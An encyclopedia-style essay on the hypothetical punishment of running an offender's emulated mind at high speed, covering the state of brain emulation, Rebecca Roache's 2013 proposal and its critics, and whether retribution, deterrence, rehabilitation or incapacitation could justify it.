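# Speeding Up Digital Minds to Lengthen Punishment or Torture

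## Emulations, running speed and subjective time

A sped-up sentence is a hypothetical punishment in which a computer runs a copy of an offender's mind faster than any brain can work, so that the offender lives through decades or centuries of confinement while only hours or days pass outside. The philosopher Rebecca Roache has discussed it as something a future justice system might consider, and a torturer could use the same technique. Nobody can do it today. The case interests philosophers because it separates how long a punishment lasts by the calendar from how much time the prisoner experiences, which have always gone together in human life.

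### What an emulation is

An emulation is a program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A language model trained on a prisoner's diary could likewise write a convincing letter home without containing anything that works like the prisoner's mind.

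Uploading means scanning a person's brain and running the result as an emulation, whether or not the original survives. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one possible method in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Technicians turn the brain into a glass-like solid, slice it thinly and photograph the slices under automated microscopes. Software assembles the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. Engineers then combine the map with neuroscientific theory of how each type of neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) computes, and run the emulation on a powerful computer. The resulting mind could live in a virtual world or control a robot body.

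### The speed factor

A brain's cells limit how fast it can think. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. A program's speed depends on the computer running it, and a faster computer completes the same steps sooner, with the same results. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that processors already run millions of times faster than neurons fire. They conclude that, given enough hardware, humanlike digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people do, and perhaps millions.

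Comparing ticks with firings overstates the gain somewhat, because a processor needs many ticks to compute what one neuron does next, and usually simulates many neurons. Running more hardware in parallel can make up some of the difference, but it costs more. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom also expect near-proportional costs at low speeds, with each further gain more expensive as the hardware approaches its limits.

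The speed factor is the number of times faster than a biological brain an emulation runs. Clock time is time as an ordinary clock beside the computer measures it. Subjective time, the amount of life the emulation goes through, follows from the two:

subjective time = clock time × speed factor

A thousand years contain about 8.77 million hours. At a speed factor of one million, then, an emulation gets through a millennium in about 8.8 hours. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky round this to eight and a half.) Some other cases:

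| Subjective time | Clock time at a factor of 1,000 | Clock time at a factor of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
| 4 years | 35 hours | 2 minutes |
| 30 years | 11 days | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 8.8 hours |

If a court instead set the sentence at four years of clock time, a prisoner running 1,000 times faster would experience 4,000 years. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year sentence for an upload should mean four years of clock time or of subjective time. They propose, without arguing for it, the principle that subjective duration is what counts.

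### What the prisoner would notice

If an imprisoned emulation lives in a virtual world, and the same computer runs both at the same factor, the emulation could not tell how fast it was running. Detecting a change of speed requires comparing one process with another, and the clock on the wall, boiling water and the emulation's own simulated pulse would all speed up together. The operator could double the speed at noon, or halt the computer for a month, and the emulation would pass from one thought to the next as before.

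A view of the outside world changes this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that runs at a factor of 1,000 and watches through a video camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. One second outside is 17 minutes for the upload, which finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. A real mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would be nearly seven minutes for the upload. At a factor of one million, the fall would last more than four days, and the mug would look motionless to the upload.

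A prisoner in a sped-up cell would be cut off from everyone living at normal speed, even if the jailers did not intend it, because ordinary conversation would be impossible. At a factor of 1,000, a visitor's three-second greeting lasts 50 minutes for the prisoner, and a one-hour visit takes up six weeks of the prisoner's life. Company would have to come from other emulations running at a similar speed, and they would have to be nearby. Hanson calculates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet well in virtual reality, because of signal delay.

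### Subjective, felt and judged duration

"Subjective time" here means how much mental life took place, not how long it seemed to take, as in everyday speech. A person can therefore be wrong about how much subjective time they have lived through. An emulation that spends 35 clock hours in a virtual cell, running at a speed-up factor of 1,000, has lived through four years of subjective time, even if it believes or feels that the time was shorter or longer.

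Felt duration is the conscious experience of time as passing slowly or quickly. A dull lecture can drag even for a student who watches the clock and knows exactly how many minutes have passed. Judged duration is a belief about how much time has passed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention a person who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, though the afternoon need not have felt quick to that person. Philosophers have not settled what felt duration consists in. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen examines two recent analyses and finds both attractive.

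Speeding up an emulation multiplies the subjective time that passes for it in a given period of real time. If experience depends on the sequence of steps in the program, a subjective year of imprisonment feels the same at any speed. Several other imaginable ways of lengthening a prison sentence would have different effects.

Drugs are the most readily available way to change how time seems to pass. A stimulant can make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that even cocaine does much to the speed of the brain's basic computations. They think it more likely that the brain moves faster from one thought to the next and spends less subjective time on each. An hour on the drug is therefore still an hour of subjective time, even if it seems longer.

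Implanted memories would change only judged duration. A prisoner who wakes after ten minutes with vivid memories of thirty years in a cell will believe that thirty years have passed, and may suffer badly from the belief, but will not have lived through those years. A treatment that extended the human lifespan to a thousand years would add real subjective time, but at a speed factor of one, so the state would have to run the prison for the full thousand years.

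### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain or produced a complete emulation of a fruit fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the task into recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections, and running a model built from both. Recording is the furthest behind. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells and spikes. Recordings of larval zebrafish cover about 80% of neurons, but mostly at rates too slow to detect individual spikes.

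Mapping has gone faster. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced in September the largest brain map so far, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling them remains out of reach. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that human checkers had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. They also estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

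The fly map caused some public alarm about digital suffering. Within days people were posting videos of a "fly brain" playing video games, and one Reddit user suggested that the experimenters were torturing it. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to guess or fit these, and one well-known fly model gives every neuron the same values. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

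Detailed models also run slowly. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the machine needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, and that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. At 1/32 of real time, simulating a thirty-year sentence would take 960 years.

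Cruder models need much less computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second. If human neurons took the same, running a human brain at ordinary speed would need between 6% and 80% of Fugaku's peak capacity, and running it a million times faster would need roughly 60,000 to 800,000 such machines. These figures are very rough and probably too low, since nobody knows whether neurons that simple would preserve a person's mind. They also cover only arithmetic, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips are now tighter limits for brains of mammalian size.

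Scientists in the field nonetheless expect to emulate a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains are three to eight years off and that a human one is "likely a few decades away". These estimates are for any working emulation, and a fast one would presumably come later.

### Whether a program can feel

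If an emulation felt nothing, a thousand years in a virtual cell would punish nobody, and running the program faster would make no moral difference. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin their discussion of speed with "Suppose that an upload could be sentient", and Shulman and Bostrom likewise assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey.

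The case for thinking that digital minds could be conscious starts from the idea that a brain is special because of how it functions, and that other materials could perform the same functions. In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon gradually replaces a person's neurons with artificial parts that do the same job, and the person goes on thinking and talking as before. If feeling required living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement without changing what the person thinks or does, which defenders of the argument find hard to believe. Opponents reply that running the right computation may not be enough for experience, and that a biological body may be necessary. Some people who accept that machines could be conscious still have doubts about emulations. They think brain-like chips are better candidates because the chips would physically replicate the brain's functions,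 while software arguably only simulates them.

These arguments all appear in the answers Caviola and Saad collected from 67 experts in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They included digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one, with 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

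These dates are of little use for predicting when emulations will arrive. Respondents rated brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, at a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of coming first, compared with 50% for machine learning. The 20% estimate for 2030 is therefore mostly a forecast about AI systems of the present type, which don't reproduce any particular person's brain and could not be punished in a convict's place.

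Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The differences within the sample are consistent with this. Specialists in digital minds gave a median probability of about 50% for a digital mind by 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15%. Seven people are too few to settle much, but I lean towards the lower figures on timing.

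## Proposals to lengthen prison sentences by speeding up the prisoner's mind

Rebecca Roache brought the idea of a sped-up sentence to a wide public with a blog post she wrote in response to a murder case. On 2 August 2013 a judge in Birmingham gave Magdelena Luczak and her partner, Mariusz Krezolek, mandatory life sentences for murdering Luczak's four-year-old son, Daniel Pelka (Cox, 2013, *R v Mariusz Krezolek and Magdelena Luczak*). They had starved and beaten him for months, forced him to swallow salt and held him under cold water until he passed out. The judge required each of them to serve at least 30 years, double the starting point for the minimum term, before the Parole Board could consider release.

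Roache published *Enhanced punishment* the same day. In it, she called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate" for the crime. The couple would have food, clean cells, exercise, medical care and a complaints procedure, none of which Daniel had had. She did not want the death penalty back, but asked whether technology could make the punishment more severe without drastic changes to the British legal system.

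She also got some of the law wrong. She described thirty years as the most severe punishment available in the UK, and wrote that the pair would then go free. In fact an English judge can impose a whole life order, which leaves no chance of parole, and Cox's thirty years was a minimum. Roache accepted the correction when readers pointed this out. It weakens her example, because existing law could have supplied some of the severity she thought was missing. (Neither prisoner came near the minimum. Luczak killed herself in July 2015 and Krezolek died of a heart attack six months later.)

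### The four technologies

Roache's post began with life extension. If medicine could halt ageing, a life sentence might last several hundred years. Prisons would cost more, but Roache suggested that the work of a longer-lived population could offset this. When a commenter doubted that any society would give criminals a scarce treatment, she replied that prisons already use public money, which is also limited.

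She also considered changing how prisoners perceive time. Studies had found that time seems to pass more slowly for people who are afraid, who have taken certain drugs or whose body temperature is low. Prison designers could use such findings to build special institutions where the worst criminals' sentences would drag as much as possible. And robots could replace prison officers. Human officers need prisoners to be fairly content in order to manage them safely, and Roache thought this limits how unpleasant a prison can be. (David Wallace replied in the comments that many prisons with human staff have been very cruel.)

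Only the uploading proposal involves a sped-up sentence. Roache took the arithmetic from an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Nick Bostrom, who was interested in how much a fast mind could get done. Bostrom wrote that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. In Roache's version, the state would upload a criminal's mind, run it a million times faster than normal, and have it serve 1,000 years of hard labour in eight and a half hours.

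Treatment and rehabilitation would follow. If the whole process had to fit into a twelve-hour day, this stage would last about three and a half hours, which the criminal would experience as 400 years. At the end of the day, the offender could return to a biological body, if the technology allowed it, or go into exile in a simulated world. Roache doubted that anyone would ever settle the questions about personal identity well enough to make this practical.

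Of the four technologies, only life extension and uploading would add subjective time.

### The argument

The post reads mostly as a complaint about leniency, and Roache set out the reasoning properly only later. In April 2014 Roache, in *More cyborg justice*, an interview with a blogger called André, admitted that the issue had not been clear in her own mind when she wrote the post. Put together from her posts and her replies to readers, the argument goes roughly like this:

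1. Punishment should be proportional to the crime.
2. The state must not punish anyone inhumanely, however cruel the crime was.
3. For some crimes, such as torturing and murdering a child, the most severe humane punishment now available is less than proportional.
4. Technology might make punishment more severe without making it inhumane.
5. So people who insist on proportional punishment should favour using the technology.

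Roache holds that punishment must be humane. She opposes torture and the death penalty, and she does not condone making prisoners' lives so unpleasant that they are not worth living. She is less committed to strict proportionality. She believes that desert must play a central part in any system of punishment, mainly because it protects the innocent. A state that cared only about preventing crime might imprison maltreated children who carry a gene linked to later antisocial behaviour. But she says she is not a pure retributivist, and she examines strict proportionality largely from the point of view of people who are. Her conclusion applies to those people, and she describes it as her "initial sense" of what they would have to accept.

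Roache argues that the sentence was too light by imagining that people had to choose between Daniel's fate and thirty years in prison. She thinks nobody would choose Daniel's fate, though people should split about evenly if the two were equally bad. This is a reasonable argument that the punishment was less bad than the crime, but it does little to support longer sentences. Roache also concludes from the case that a long period of milder suffering cannot always match a short period of intense suffering. If no number of years in an ordinary cell is as bad as what Daniel went through, then a thousand years is not enough either, and speeding up the prisoner's mind doesn't help.

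The claim that technology could make punishment more severe without making it inhumane started as an assumption. In a reply under the original post, Roache used the term "humanity gap" for how much harsher sentences could become before they were inhumane. Her example of a punishment near that boundary was Nutraloaf, which American prisons serve to misbehaving inmates. The food is designed to be as boring as possible without being painful, and prisons have faced legal challenges over it.

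Roache wrote that life in prison should be worth living, but that for the worst criminals it should not be much better than death. There seems to be very little room between these two limits for punishing an uploaded prisoner. An ordinary sentence can meet both conditions and still be severe, because it uses up years that the prisoner could have spent in freedom. A thousand-year sentence run at high speed uses up only one day, so nearly all of the harm must come from what the thousand years are like. If they are worth living, even barely, it is hard to see how they leave the prisoner worse off, except through lasting damage or the loss of everyone the prisoner knew. If they are not worth living, they violate Roache's own standard. Owen Schaefer raised a similar problem in the comments on the day's post.

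By April 2014, Roache had doubts of her own, having realised that it's often unclear whether a new technology makes a punishment more or less severe. She also suspected that by "humane" people largely mean "familiar". If so, ordinary prisons need the same scrutiny as futuristic ones.

### Would it be cheaper?

Roache wrote that serving 1,000 years as an upload would obviously be "much cheaper for the taxpayer" than serving them in real time with an extended lifespan. This may be true, but not mainly because the prisoner's mind would run faster.

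On Hanson's estimate, the cost of the hardware rises in proportion to speed. Suppose that it costs *c* to run an emulation for one hour at ordinary speed. At a speed factor of *s*, each clock hour costs *s* times as much, but a sentence of *T* subjective hours takes only *T* ÷ *s* clock hours:

computing cost = (*c* × *s*) × (*T* ÷ *s*) = *c* × *T*

Running a mind faster needs more computing power but for proportionally less time, so a subjective year takes the same total amount of computing at any speed. The hardware that runs one prisoner a million times faster than normal for 8.8 hours could instead run a million prisoners at normal speed for the same time.

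Memory is a small exception, because a faster sentence occupies it for less time. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. But Grace reports Hanson's estimate that memory costs as much as computing only when an emulation runs at a millionth of human speed or slower, so at human speed memory costs at most about a millionth as much as computing.

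The cost of running an emulation stays proportional to its speed only up to about a million times human speed. Hanson guessed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the absolute maximum speedup is perhaps a billion. *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, gives some of the reasoning for the figure of one million. The fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts, so if a program needs 10,000 circuit cycles to compute one neuron's firing, the emulation runs a million times faster than a brain. This assumes cheap energy and cooling. If they are expensive, costs stop being proportional at a lower speed, and a court that wanted to save money on computing would run the prisoner's emulation more slowly.

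The possible saving depends on the cost of a prison place, which The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, a later interview with Roache, puts at more than £30,000 per prisoner a year. At £30,000, a thousand years in real time would cost £30 million. Ignoring the cost of the upload, an uploaded prisoner would be cheaper if the computing cost less than £3.42 per subjective hour.

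But nobody currently pays that £30 million. Thirty years in an ordinary prison costs £900,000 at the same rate. The state would have to run the emulation for about 10p per subjective hour to give an offender 1,000 subjective years for that amount. Even the simplified brain models described earlier would need at least 6% of the supercomputer Fugaku to run one human brain at ordinary speed, and nobody could rent that for £3.42 an hour, let alone 10p. Computing would probably be much cheaper by the time uploading was possible, but falling prices are also a reason to run a sentence slowly and do most of the computing later.

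The state would save on food, cells and staff. Most of that saving would come from uploading the prisoner, even without a speedup, since an emulation doesn't eat and its cell is software. Speeding up the emulation saves clock time, so the state would need to survive, and keep the computer secure and supervised, for only a day instead of a thousand years.

Even the saving on staff assumes that nobody needs to watch the prisoner. At a factor of one million, a supervisor's ten-minute break would last 19 years for the prisoner. Any guard, doctor or inspector who could respond in time would have to be an emulation running at the same speed, and would need about as much computing as the prisoner. Rehabilitating one offender for 400 subjective years would also require at least one therapist running at the same speed for much of that time, unless software that isn't a person could reform the prisoner.

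### The Aeon interview

The first reactions to the post came from specialist sites. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) objected on behalf of people who want life extension for its benefits, and warned that states soon apply methods designed for the worst offenders to anyone without power and influence. Symons, in *Death's too good for these crims, says Oxford bioethicist*, found it hard to see how the methods could avoid being inhumane. Symons also confused uploading with the proposals about perception, describing it as a way of slowing prisoners' experience of time by stimulating brain activity.

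The idea became widely known in March 2014, when the online magazine *Aeon* published "Hell on Earth", an interview by Ross Andersen with Roache and her colleagues Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. In the opening, which the blog Afflictor reprinted, Andersen began with the thought that Hitler had "got off easy" and wrote that life extension or time-slowing drugs could soon let humans create "an artificial hell".

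Roache told Andersen that the Pelka case had made her wonder about extending the worst criminals' lives, because many people seem to escape their punishment by dying. But she soon realised that extending a prisoner's life might make the punishment more lenient. Most American prisoners on death row appeal to have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment, so they apparently prefer a long time in prison to a short time followed by death. This reasoning applies to prisoners who would otherwise die in their cells, but not to someone like Luczak, who could have hoped for release at 57. For her, the extra centuries in prison would have replaced freedom rather than death.

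Andersen then asked about altering a murderer's brain so that the murderer experienced a 1,000-year sentence. In the excerpt that Gizmodo republished, Roache replied that some drugs distort people's sense of time, so one could imagine a pill that made someone feel they were serving a thousand years. She had found no case of a prison using time dilation as a punishment. The closest example was interrogation, where constant or fluctuating light keeps people from knowing the time of day and makes them more dependent on the interrogator.

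Roache also discussed eternal punishment in the interview. Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"* quotes her as saying that even one life term for every person killed in the Second World War would give Hitler a long but finite sentence. The only crime she could imagine justifying an eternal sentence was something like deliberately running a physics experiment with a decent chance of destroying the planet and all future generations.

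Most press coverage focused on the pill. Slashdot's *Time Dilation Drug Could Let Heinous Criminals Serve 1,000 Year Sentences* summarised a *Telegraph* story and repeated the mistaken claim that thirty years was the maximum sentence. Complex (2014) added the original post's passage about uploading and taxpayers. HuffPost UK's *Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year Sentences* warned that quotations out of context can sound more definite than the speaker intended.

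The *Daily Mail* called Roache a scientist, and according to *The Long and Short*, the story turned into one about her running a laboratory that developed these products. Someone on Twitter compared her to Josef Mengele, who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz.

A few writers discussed the merits of these proposals. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* called both the ideas and present-day prisons outrageous, and Luke Davies argued on the Practical Ethics blog that these technologies would be a form of torture. A contributor to the magazine Eastwest doubted that victims or society would be satisfied with a forty-year sentence served in one night, and questioned whether anyone would want to wake from decades of isolation with a body that still had its whole life ahead.

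### Considering and endorsing

Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, made the harshest criticism of how Roache had presented the idea. He complained that the original post mentioned no ethical objections, and said that Oxford ethicists habitually imagine a terrible use of biotechnology, give the arguments for it and almost none against, and then claim to be neutral. Roache answered that evaluating an idea is different from endorsing it. She had argued in a 2008 paper that ethicists should assess technologies before they arrive. She also denied Schulman's implication that she was a transhumanist.

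Schulman exaggerated somewhat. Roache ends the post by acknowledging that people can debate whether these methods are humane, in a paragraph she had edited in August 2013, after the first comments. But she first lists many ways to make prisoners suffer more, and she offers technology as the answer to how to ensure "sufficient" punishment, so a reader could fairly take the post as advocacy. Roache more or less conceded this when another reader made the point more politely. She said the post was much more emotional than her usual writing, and that she would have taken more care if she had known how many people would read it.

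In her formal reply, *The future of punishment* (March 2014), Roache said that she endorsed none of the punishments and was not proposing any reform of criminal justice. She noted that *Star Trek* had portrayed a similar sentence without anyone calling its writers evil. She was interested in what the cases reveal about punishment, such as whether it needs to be unpleasant and whether sentences should get longer as people live longer. She also worried that governments might adopt new technologies in prisons before thinking about the ethics.

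In the interview with André a few weeks later, Roache suggested using technology to shorten punishment rather than lengthen it. She found it "quite horrifying" that the present system can lock people up when they are very young and never let them out alive. She thought a technology that could achieve the aims of punishment humanely and quickly would be better than taking decades of someone's life. Her example was a drug that causes intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime, which offenders might choose instead of a long prison term. Speeding up an offender's mind would also leave them more years outside prison, but they would still experience the full sentence.

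### What happened to the project

Roache, Sandberg and Maslen were meanwhile writing a paper, "Cyborg justice: punishment in the age of transformative technology", which they discussed at a work-in-progress meeting at Oxford's Uehiro Centre, according to Practical Ethics. It covered much more than harsher sentences. According to the abstract of a seminar on the project, published by the University of Oxford, technology could also undermine existing punishments or make them more severe than anyone intended. One of Roache's examples was a future in which most people have a phone implanted under the skin. To stop inmates from making calls, prisons would have to operate on them, probably without consent.

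The paper was still unfinished when The Long and Short interviewed her some time after Luczak's death in 2015. "Really it's a book," she said. By then she had moved somewhat closer to retributivism. She said the research had challenged her progressive views about rehabilitation, and that society would still need to punish criminals even if prisons became good at reforming them. The Next Web republished the article in May 2018 as *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment*.

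The next version of the idea to attract wide attention came from Hashem Al-Ghaili, a molecular biologist and science communicator, who released a video in June 2024 about an imaginary prison system called Cognify. According to Verdict, offenders could choose between an ordinary sentence and a brain implant that gave them AI-generated memories tailored to their crime, which were meant to rehabilitate them. Jones (2024) reports in *Scientist teases virtual prison where individuals can serve decades* that Al-Ghaili thinks Cognify could be ready in less than a decade if researchers overcame the ethical restrictions on testing.

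Fox 41 Yakima described time as passing more slowly in the prisoner's mind, but nothing in Cognify's design would make a biological brain run faster. Its implanted memories, like any others, would change only how much time the prisoner thinks has passed.

Some recent academic work takes different positions. Arandjelović, in *Crime & Punishment*, also starts from what victims and offenders experience, but rejects prison as a punishment altogether. He argues that it fails to ensure that the right individual is punished and that courts cannot adjust it well enough to the seriousness of the crime. He would bring back corporal punishment, which is short and intense, whereas Roache's post looked for a punishment that was long and mild. Mogensen disputes the assumption behind sped-up sentences that subjective time is the right measure of how much a digital mind suffers.

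## Whether the aims of punishment could justify a sped-up sentence

Legal systems usually imprison people for four reasons: offenders deserve it (retribution), the threat discourages crime (deterrence), prison may reform them (rehabilitation), and they can't harm the public while inside (incapacitation). Roache finds only the first philosophically interesting. She writes that if a state cares only about consequences, it can gather data on which technologies produce the best results and use those. Some of the relevant data on sped-up sentences already exist, and they are discouraging.

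### Incapacitation

Prison protects the public while the offender is confined, and making the sentence feel longer adds nothing to that protection. A thirty-year sentence confines a murderer for almost 11,000 days, whereas a thousand-year sentence served at a speed factor of one million confines him for about nine hours. The legal scholar Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, notes that locking up car thieves prevents car thefts however the thieves experience their confinement.

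The offender would also come out young. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US National Institute of Justice, offending falls steeply at about age 35, and even the most prolific offenders change as they get older. Someone who enters an ordinary prison at 20 for thirty years leaves at 50, while someone who serves the time as an emulation and then returns to their own body would still be 20. Perhaps a thousand years of experience would calm a person as much as middle age does, but that depends on how much of the usual decline in offending comes from experience rather than from an ageing brain and body.

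Roache's alternative of permanent exile in a simulated world would protect the public even at ordinary speed, because the offender would never be let out.

### Deterrence

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin concludes from several decades of research that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Speeding up a sentence could make it more severe, but it would not make the police more likely to catch the offender.

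Nagin singles out five studies as convincing, four of which concern heavier penalties. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law, under which people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more for a third. They compared these people with others who had one such conviction and had been tried for a second such felony, but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison, and the arrest rate was about 20% lower in the group facing a third strike. But the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of the crimes avoided.

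The other three studies found no clear deterrent effect. Raphael and Ludwig saw no apparent effect from Project Exile, under which federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, sought much longer sentences for felons who committed gun crimes. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found no significant drop in offending at 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to harsher adult ones. Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached that threshold, but found no convincing evidence that they offended less.

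The largest effect came from a short punishment. In a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, people with unpaid court fines tended to pay when they faced an almost certain jail term, even a short one.

Nagin infers that deterrence has diminishing returns: lengthening a short sentence may deter people, while lengthening a long one has little or possibly no effect. A jump from thirty years to a thousand would start where the returns are already low. None of these studies tested anything like a thousand-year sentence, which might frighten people in a way that an extra decade doesn't. But a threat can deter only people who know about it, and the National Institute of Justice reports that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. The Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* (2024), a literature review for England and Wales, also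 found no robust evidence that more severe sentences deter more.

Some evidence does favor longer sentences. City Journal's *Why Incarceration Matters* cites two US Sentencing Commission studies, of inmates released in 2005 and 2010, to argue that sentences of more than 60 months prevent reoffending better than shorter ones. An earlier review by Nagin, Cullen and Jonson found that prison has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, but it compared prison with penalties served outside prison, so both findings could be right. In any case, the prisoners in the Commission's studies served years of calendar time, during which their lives outside changed as well. Any benefit from those sentences therefore gives little reason to impose a thousand subjective years on a digital mind.

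A sped-up sentence might even deter less than an ordinary one. People predict their future feelings poorly, as Kolber notes, and someone planning a robbery might think mainly about being home by the evening. They wouldn't have to fear losing a job, a home or their children's early years to a long absence. The shame of arrest would remain, and Nagin thinks such informal consequences can be far worse than the formal penalty, but they don't require a thousand years of confinement.

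### Rehabilitation

Extra subjective years could help rehabilitation more than the other aims of punishment, because reform takes time. Roache suggests that centuries might be enough to reform people who now seem beyond help, such as an 80-year-old psychopathic serial killer. Thiriot, in *Altering Prisoners' Sense of Time*, argues that changing how prisoners experience time would serve retribution and fail at every other aim. This is a fair criticism of a drug that only makes a year feel like a century, since the prisoner still has just one year in which to learn a trade or think about the crime, whereas a sped-up emulation would actually have a century of subjective time in which to do so.

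But Roache's several hundred years of treatment come after 1,000 years of hard labour, and prison research gives little reason to expect that the labour would help reform the offender. The National Institute of Justice says that inmates learn better criminal methods from each other and may lose their fear of going back to prison. A state that mainly wanted reform would start the treatment at once and release the offender when it worked, whether that took five subjective years or five hundred. Even then, Roache asks whether it would be unfair to hold someone for centuries for a small chance of success.

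*Respect, Punishment and Mandatory Neurointerventions* (Holmen 2021) discusses a limit on punishment proposed by the philosopher Zachary Hoskins. Hoskins thinks the state owes offenders respect as people who can always reform, so punishment should not undermine their prospects of reforming. Punishment can do this by damaging their capacity for moral reflection or destroying their motivation. A sped-up sentence would break this limit if centuries of isolation wore down the offender's capacity for moral reflection. A shorter sped-up sentence, with company and something worthwhile to do, might not break it.

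### Retribution

The case for speeding up a sentence rests mostly on desert, because speeding it up does little for the other aims of punishment. The first objections to that case appeared in the comments on Roache's original post.

David Wallace objected that nobody needs new technology to make punishment hurt more. Whips, racks, branding irons and starvation diets are "well-developed and mature technologies". Britain doesn't use them because it regards such suffering as wrong for the state to inflict, even on people who have inflicted as much on others. In Wallace's view, Britain has therefore already rejected the idea that a punishment must cause as much suffering as the crime. A retributivist who accepts this doesn't need uploading and can settle for a penalty that is very severe in absolute terms, as thirty years without liberty surely is. One who still insists on equal suffering could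 use the old cruelties instead of uploading.

Roache replied by appealing to her assumption that there is a "humanity gap" between the harshest current sentences and inhumane ones. This answers Wallace only if the gap exists and there is a reason to fill it. A retributivist could say that when the state can't make the punishment match the crime, it should come as close as decency allows. But the state could do that by simpler means, such as a whole life order, a smaller cell or duller food. One of Roache's co-authors later wrote, in another comment thread on the blog, that deliberately making prison worse doesn't require high technology and seems hard to justify.

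Owen Schaefer doubted that a sped-up sentence could be anything other than lenient or torture. Most convicts prefer life in prison to execution, as Roache herself later pointed out, and most prisoners serving life aren't constantly trying to kill themselves. They apparently find life in prison worth having, so a state that gave them centuries more of it might be doing them a favour. The added years would clearly be a harm if the operators of an emulation made them too unpleasant to be worth living, but deliberately causing that much distress is psychological torture. A state prepared to do that might as well use isolation and beatings, which are available now and probably much cheaper.

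Schaefer's dilemma is especially hard to escape for a sped-up sentence, because the added years replace almost no time in freedom. One possible reply is to reject Schaefer's tentative assumption that added years do harm only when they are not worth living. Somebody might find every day in a virtual cell bearable and still badly want not to spend a thousand years there between today and tomorrow. If frustrating such a strong preference is a harm, the sentence could be a punishment without being torture. I think this reply works, but it doesn't help Roache's original case much, because she complained that a bearable life in prison was too lenient for Luczak and Krezolek.

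### Davies and Sandberg

Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, would prohibit these punishments. He doubts that any crime is bad enough for the state to consider only retribution. He argues that even for a pure retributivist, thirty years in prison is severe, and a term more than ten times as long as a normal life would be grossly inhumane. He also expects that many more prisoners would try to kill themselves if they faced such terms, so Schaefer's observation about people now serving life sentences might not apply to them.

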